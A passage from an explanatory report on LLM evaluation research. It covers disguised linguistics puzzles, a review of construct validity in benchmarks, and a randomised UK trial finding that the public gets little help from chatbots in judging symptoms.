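It is less clear how much of the fall from 0.59 to 0.48 has the same cause, since a strange spelling might make a puzzle harder for anyone. Khouja and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 172 people to an original or disguised version of one of six fairly easy puzzles. The disguise lowered people's scores by 5.7 percentage points. On the same six puzzles, it lowered the models' average by 8.6 points, but it lowered the scores of reasoning models, the strongest type, by only 5.8. That is about the same as the fall for people, which leaves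 little of the reasoning models' fall to attribute to lost knowledge. The result may be different for the hard puzzles, which the trial did not include.

The disguise might also interfere with tokenisation, the step that cuts text into the chunks a model processes. The researchers tried forcing one model, Aya-23-35B, to process the words letter by letter, but this did not help: its score on the disguised puzzles fell from 0.050 to 0.035. The model's score was already so low that the test had little room to show an effect, and stronger models might respond differently.

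Other results make knowledge of the languages a more plausible explanation. Across the models, scores fell by more than half a point on the 0-to-1 scale for puzzles in Japanese, Finnish and Italian, all of which have plenty of text online. Among the harder puzzles, the drop was generally larger for languages with more speakers. Khouja and colleagues (2026) also tested some models on five puzzles from the 2025 contest before the puzzles appeared online. Disguising these puzzles lowered scores by a similar amount. This suggests that the models had been using knowledge of the languages and had not simply memorised old puzzles, though five puzzles is a small sample. The team published the benchmark at the International Conference on Learning Representations.

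### What benchmarks measure

The linguistics puzzles deal with one way a score can mislead. *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), reviews how well benchmarks in general support the claims researchers make from them. Mahdi and Rocher were the senior authors.

The review examines construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe a trait such as extraversion directly and have to infer it from questionnaire answers. The review divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems, the phenomenon is mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key. A model that remembers the answers gets a high score, but that score is weak evidence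 that it can reason.

The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, which a keyword search reduced to 2,189. An LLM narrowed these to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Nearly all of these papers had a weakness in at least one area.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they set out to measure | 78.2% |
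| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Took all their questions from whatever data was easily available | 12.3% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |

The lack of statistics is perhaps the easiest fault to fix. Suppose one model gets 80 out of 100 questions right and another gets 84. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the 4-point gap could easily be due to chance. Without such an estimate, a ranking can look more certain than it is.

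The Oxford Internet Institute's press release *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) said that around half of the benchmarks aimed to measure abstract ideas "without clearly defining what those terms mean". The review's own figures differ slightly. About 22% of the papers gave no definition, and roughly another 37% defined a concept on which researchers disagree, such as harmlessness. A disputed definition is still useful, because readers can see how a paper uses the term and decide whether they accept it.

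The percentages are also less exact than they look. Two reviewers independently assessed a sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to agreeing about 76% of the time. Most of the other papers had only one main reviewer. Bean and colleagues acknowledged this, and that they had left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Developers use some of those benchmarks to promote new models, so the review is better evidence about academic practice than about industry practice.

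The authors made eight recommendations:

- Define the phenomenon, and test its parts separately if it has several.
- Measure only that phenomenon. A model that solves a logic puzzle should not fail because it put the answer in the wrong format.
- Choose questions that represent the whole task. Exams that ban calculators use convenient numbers, so they are a poor guide to arithmetic with large ones.
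- Explain the limitations of any data taken from an older benchmark.
- Prepare for contamination, which occurs when test questions get into training data, by keeping some questions secret.
- Report uncertainty and use statistical tests to compare models.
- Study the errors to see whether models fail for the reason the test is meant to detect.
- Justify the claim that the benchmark is valid, including its relevance to real uses.

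The team turned these into a checklist but did not expect every benchmark to meet every item. They tried it on GSM8K and judged the benchmark generally valid for school maths, but were less satisfied with its use as a measure of logical reasoning. They also thought contamination had probably helped raise scores over time, since models did markedly worse on new questions of the same kind.

Mahdi was blunter in an interview with NBC News, quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Capabilities May Be Overhyped on Bogus Benchmarks, Study Finds*. He compared inferring mathematical reasoning from GSM8K to hearing a first grader add two and five correctly and concluding that a fifth grader had mastered mathematical reasoning. On whether that conclusion would be justified, he said, "I think the answer is very likely no." The comparison makes the general point well but is unfair to GSM8K, whose problems take several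 steps and require working out which sums to do.

In the press release, Mahdi praised the scale of the collaboration and said it had brought together "leading AI labs". The paper lists mostly universities, along with public bodies and non-profit groups, but none of the companies behind the best-known models. Bean made the stronger criticism in the release, saying that without shared definitions and sound measurement it is hard to know whether models are really improving.

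Kearns has since tried to measure construct validity in a master's thesis that Mahdi supervised, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026). The thesis starts from the fact that a model's scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Psychologists explain such patterns in people with latent factor models, which look for a few hidden abilities behind many test scores. With LLMs, the main "ability" that emerges is often little more than size, because larger models do better on almost everything. Computer scientists instead predict scores from size or from other scores, but this approach does not allow for measurement error in the benchmarks.

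Kearns combined the two in a model where a language model's size influences a set of hidden abilities, which in turn influence its benchmark scores, with some error. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, the combined model fitted the data better than the ordinary factor model and predicted scores on held-out tests more accurately than the size-based approach. Good predictions make it more likely that the hidden abilities are real features of the language models, but they don't establish what each ability should be called. A factor labelled "reasoning" would still need the kind of evidence that the review recommends for benchmarks.

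## The randomised trial of chatbots as medical advisers

Some health services are considering chatbots as a first point of contact for people who are unsure whether they need a doctor. LLMs do well on medical exams, as the lab's Polish study found, but a person at home has to describe the problem before a chatbot can help. In 2024 Mahdi's group ran a randomised controlled trial to test whether chatbots help the public decide what to do about symptoms. The team posted the results in 2025 as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, and *Nature Medicine* published them in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Andrew Bean was the first author and Mahdi the senior author. Rebecca Payne, a general practitioner, led the medical side, and Lionel Tarassenko was another co-author.

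### How the trial worked

The team recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research and that also helped to fund the trial. Each participant received £2.25. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups, each with a make-up similar to that of the national population. Three groups had a chatbot:

- GPT-4o, the model the public was most likely to use.
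- Llama 3, which anyone can download and adapt, and which developers were likely to use as a basis for specialised medical models.
- Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers.

People in these groups had to use the chatbot at least once per scenario and could send as many messages as they liked. They did not know which model they were using. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most people chose a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service website.

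Each participant worked through up to two of ten written scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lungs. Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The scenarios also included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to pick out what mattered.

They then chose which health service they needed from five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and named every medical condition they considered relevant. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, had listed the conditions that would fit each scenario, and naming any one of these counted as correct.

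The researchers preregistered the trial, recording their design and analysis plan before collecting the data. They departed from the plan in one respect, after a technical fault left 98 people without replies from their chatbot. They replaced those people and collected 600 answers per group, without fixing the number of people. Another 101 people dropped out partway through, in similar numbers from each group, so this probably did not distort the comparison much.

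### Three sets of results

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times each. The table shows the averages for the models alone and the upper limits for the three groups of users. The control group's figure for naming a condition comes from Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
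|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full text | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | over 40% | about 43% |

People with a chatbot were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds were 1.76 times as high, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The groups' accuracy in choosing a level of care differed by no more than about two percentage points, which chance could easily explain. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

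Mahdi told Science News that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it." His remark fits the figures for naming conditions better than those for choosing the level of care. Even with the full text, the models chose the wrong level of care almost half the time, and Llama 3, at 48.8%, did not do significantly better than the people using it. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap in naming conditions, because a longer list is more likely to contain a match and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The researchers added the tests of the models alone after preregistering the trial, so the planned comparison between chatbot users and the control group is stronger evidence.

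### A headache and a missing word

In one scenario, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, potentially fatal bleeding around the brain. One participant told GPT-4o about a "terrible headache", a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but did not mention that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o suggested it might be a migraine and advised resting in a dark, quiet room. Another participant reported the same symptoms but wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to get emergency care.

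The first participant's message left out a vital detail that was in the text they had read. A doctor might have recovered it by asking how the headache began. Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, made this point in *Medical chatbots* (Lumley, 2026), in reply to the objection that the chatbot had not been given all the facts. Lumley argued that knowing what to ask a member of the public is an important part of a doctor's training. Lumley also noted that a stiff neck, which the message did mention, is itself a sign of something very serious.

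Bean and colleagues presented the two conversations as an extreme case of inconsistent answers to similar messages, and Mahdi said that nobody knew why such subtle changes made so much difference. The example is not ideal, because sudden onset is one of the main signs that distinguish this kind of bleeding from a migraine, and a doctor's advice might have changed as well. A chatbot can also give different answers to the same message, so one pair of conversations cannot show how much the wording mattered.

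Information was lost in both directions between users and chatbots. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their scores when given the full text. Fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers included one. At a rough estimate, half or more of the users who were offered a relevant condition left it out.

The chatbots made it difficult to choose the right condition. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that people put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions.

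The researchers also read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. One user with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user gave more details. In another, it gave part of an American phone number and then recommended the Australian emergency line. Some people coped well with such errors. One user steered Llama 3 back to kidney stones after it had misread the symptoms.

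### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often use exam questions to judge whether a model is ready for medical use. To test whether such questions could have predicted the trial's results, the researchers took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. For each model and scenario, they compared the model's score on these questions with its users' score. The exam score was higher in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing the level of care. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, so the exam results did not indicate which scenarios users would find hardest.

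This is to be expected if the difficulty lies in the conversation. The writer of an exam question has already selected the relevant facts, put them in medical language and listed a few possible answers. Participants in the trial had to do this work themselves. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), which cites the trial, likewise argues that tests of medical LLMs start too late in the consultation.

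Having one LLM play the patient and talk to another seems closer to real use, and it saves the cost of recruiting people. The researchers had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, doing better than real people on both. They also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

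The simulated patients' scores were a weak guide to which scenarios real users found hard. For the level of care, real users scored only about 2 to 3 points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, and a moderate relationship for the level of care remains possible. The result still shows that this simulation could not have replaced the trial, though a better-designed one might do more.

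### Objections to the trial

Participants received a small payment to read about somebody else's symptoms, and may have skimmed the text. They knew only what was on the page, whereas a person with a real headache knows how it started and can answer further questions about it. On the other hand, the text described the symptoms in plain words, and real patients may overlook some of theirs. Bean and colleagues replied that written scenarios limit the risk to participants and allow a fair comparison between groups. They recommended moving to more realistic tests once models succeed in this one. The control group worked from the same texts, so the comparison between groups is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

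The models are also out of date. The team collected its data between August and October 2024, and developers have released several generations since. The researchers accepted that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. Mahdi argued that the models already knew so much medicine that there was little room for improvement, and that "the problem was interaction with people." His argument is fair for naming conditions but less convincing for judging the level of care needed, where the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time. Newer models may also be better at asking questions, the skill Lumley found missing.

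A third difficulty is that participants had little practice. They completed at most two scenarios, and the chatbot groups had to use a tool that some of them might not have chosen, while the control group used familiar ones. The researchers asked about earlier experience with LLMs and checked whether it affected the results, but this cannot show how much people would improve with training. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Clive Flashman (2026) of the charity Patient Safety Learning argues that the public should have such training. A trial could test whether it helps by teaching half of the chatbot users what to mention. Experience alone may not teach people when to be wary, since participants who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs for medical purposes, although they had done no better.

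### Newer systems

Some newer evidence is much more favourable to AI. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, against 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

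MAI-DxO had to decide what to ask, which makes the study a harder test than an exam and relevant to the failure over the headache. But the cases were simulated, so MAI-DxO got the facts when it asked for them, and no member of the public had to describe a symptom or decide whether to believe the answer. The study also did not measure what happened to patients, and Microsoft plans a hospital study, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The result is strong evidence that AI can diagnose difficult cases, but Mahdi and his colleagues never disputed that models could diagnose well when they had the facts.

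A Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital while physicians watched every conversation, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The physicians never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The results are encouraging about the chatbot's ability to question patients. But the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the chatbot left patients better off, and 98 people are too few to rule out rare but serious errors.

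Cotte and colleagues followed patients who used an AI platform to assess their own symptoms. According to Cheng's (2026) summary for *2 Minute Medicine*, the patients became less uncertain and made more appropriate use of health services. Unlike the participants in Mahdi's trial, they were making real decisions about their own illnesses. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, though, because a purpose-built platform may work quite differently from a general chatbot.

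Researchers have also run a randomised study with a more recent general model, GPT-5.4, but its participants were 101 physicians, who already know which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to doubt (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025). Repeating the Oxford trial with current models would show more directly whether the public now gets better advice. The original team has published its scenarios, data and code, and collected the answers in less than eight weeks.

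### Calls for testing before release

Mahdi used the trial to argue that companies and regulators should change how they judge medical AI. "We haven't been measuring what matters," he told Science News. In the press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026), he called the gap between benchmark scores and real performance "a wake-up call for AI developers and regulators". He linked it to the lab's work on construct validity and compared the testing he wanted to clinical trials of new medicines.

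The comparison with medicines is reasonable, but a drug stays the same after its trial, while developers replace their models every few months. The Oxford results appeared in a journal about 16 months after the last participant finished. A rule requiring trials would therefore have to specify which changes to a model require a new trial, and the trials would have to be quick. Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist, shares Mahdi's underlying complaint. In *AI in Healthcare*, Reiter (2026) notes that researchers rarely measure the real-world effect of health AI, although randomised trials are normally expected in medicine.

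Some public statements about the trial went further than its results. Chatbot users were worse than other participants at naming conditions, but the trial found no clear difference in how often they chose the right level of care. In the press release, Payne warned that asking an LLM about symptoms "can be dangerous". The headache conversation supports this, but the group results on choosing care do not. In a plain-language summary, Bean and colleagues wrote that "people are better off not using chatbots", which the trial supports only for naming conditions.

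Outside experts mostly agreed with the call for caution. ECRI, a non-profit patient-safety organisation, had already named misuse of AI chatbots the leading health-technology hazard of 2026. Its vice-president for device safety, Scott Lucas, told Science News that relying solely on a commercial LLM was not safe, but he expected that models and users might eventually overcome the problem. Michelle Li, a medical AI researcher at Harvard, said the trial confirmed concerns that machine-learning researchers had long discussed.

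Companies were already selling or giving away such tools. A month before the trial appeared in the journal, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how urgently to seek care. OpenAI developed it alongside its own benchmark, according to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Mahdi plans to study how people use chatbots in other languages and how their use changes over time.
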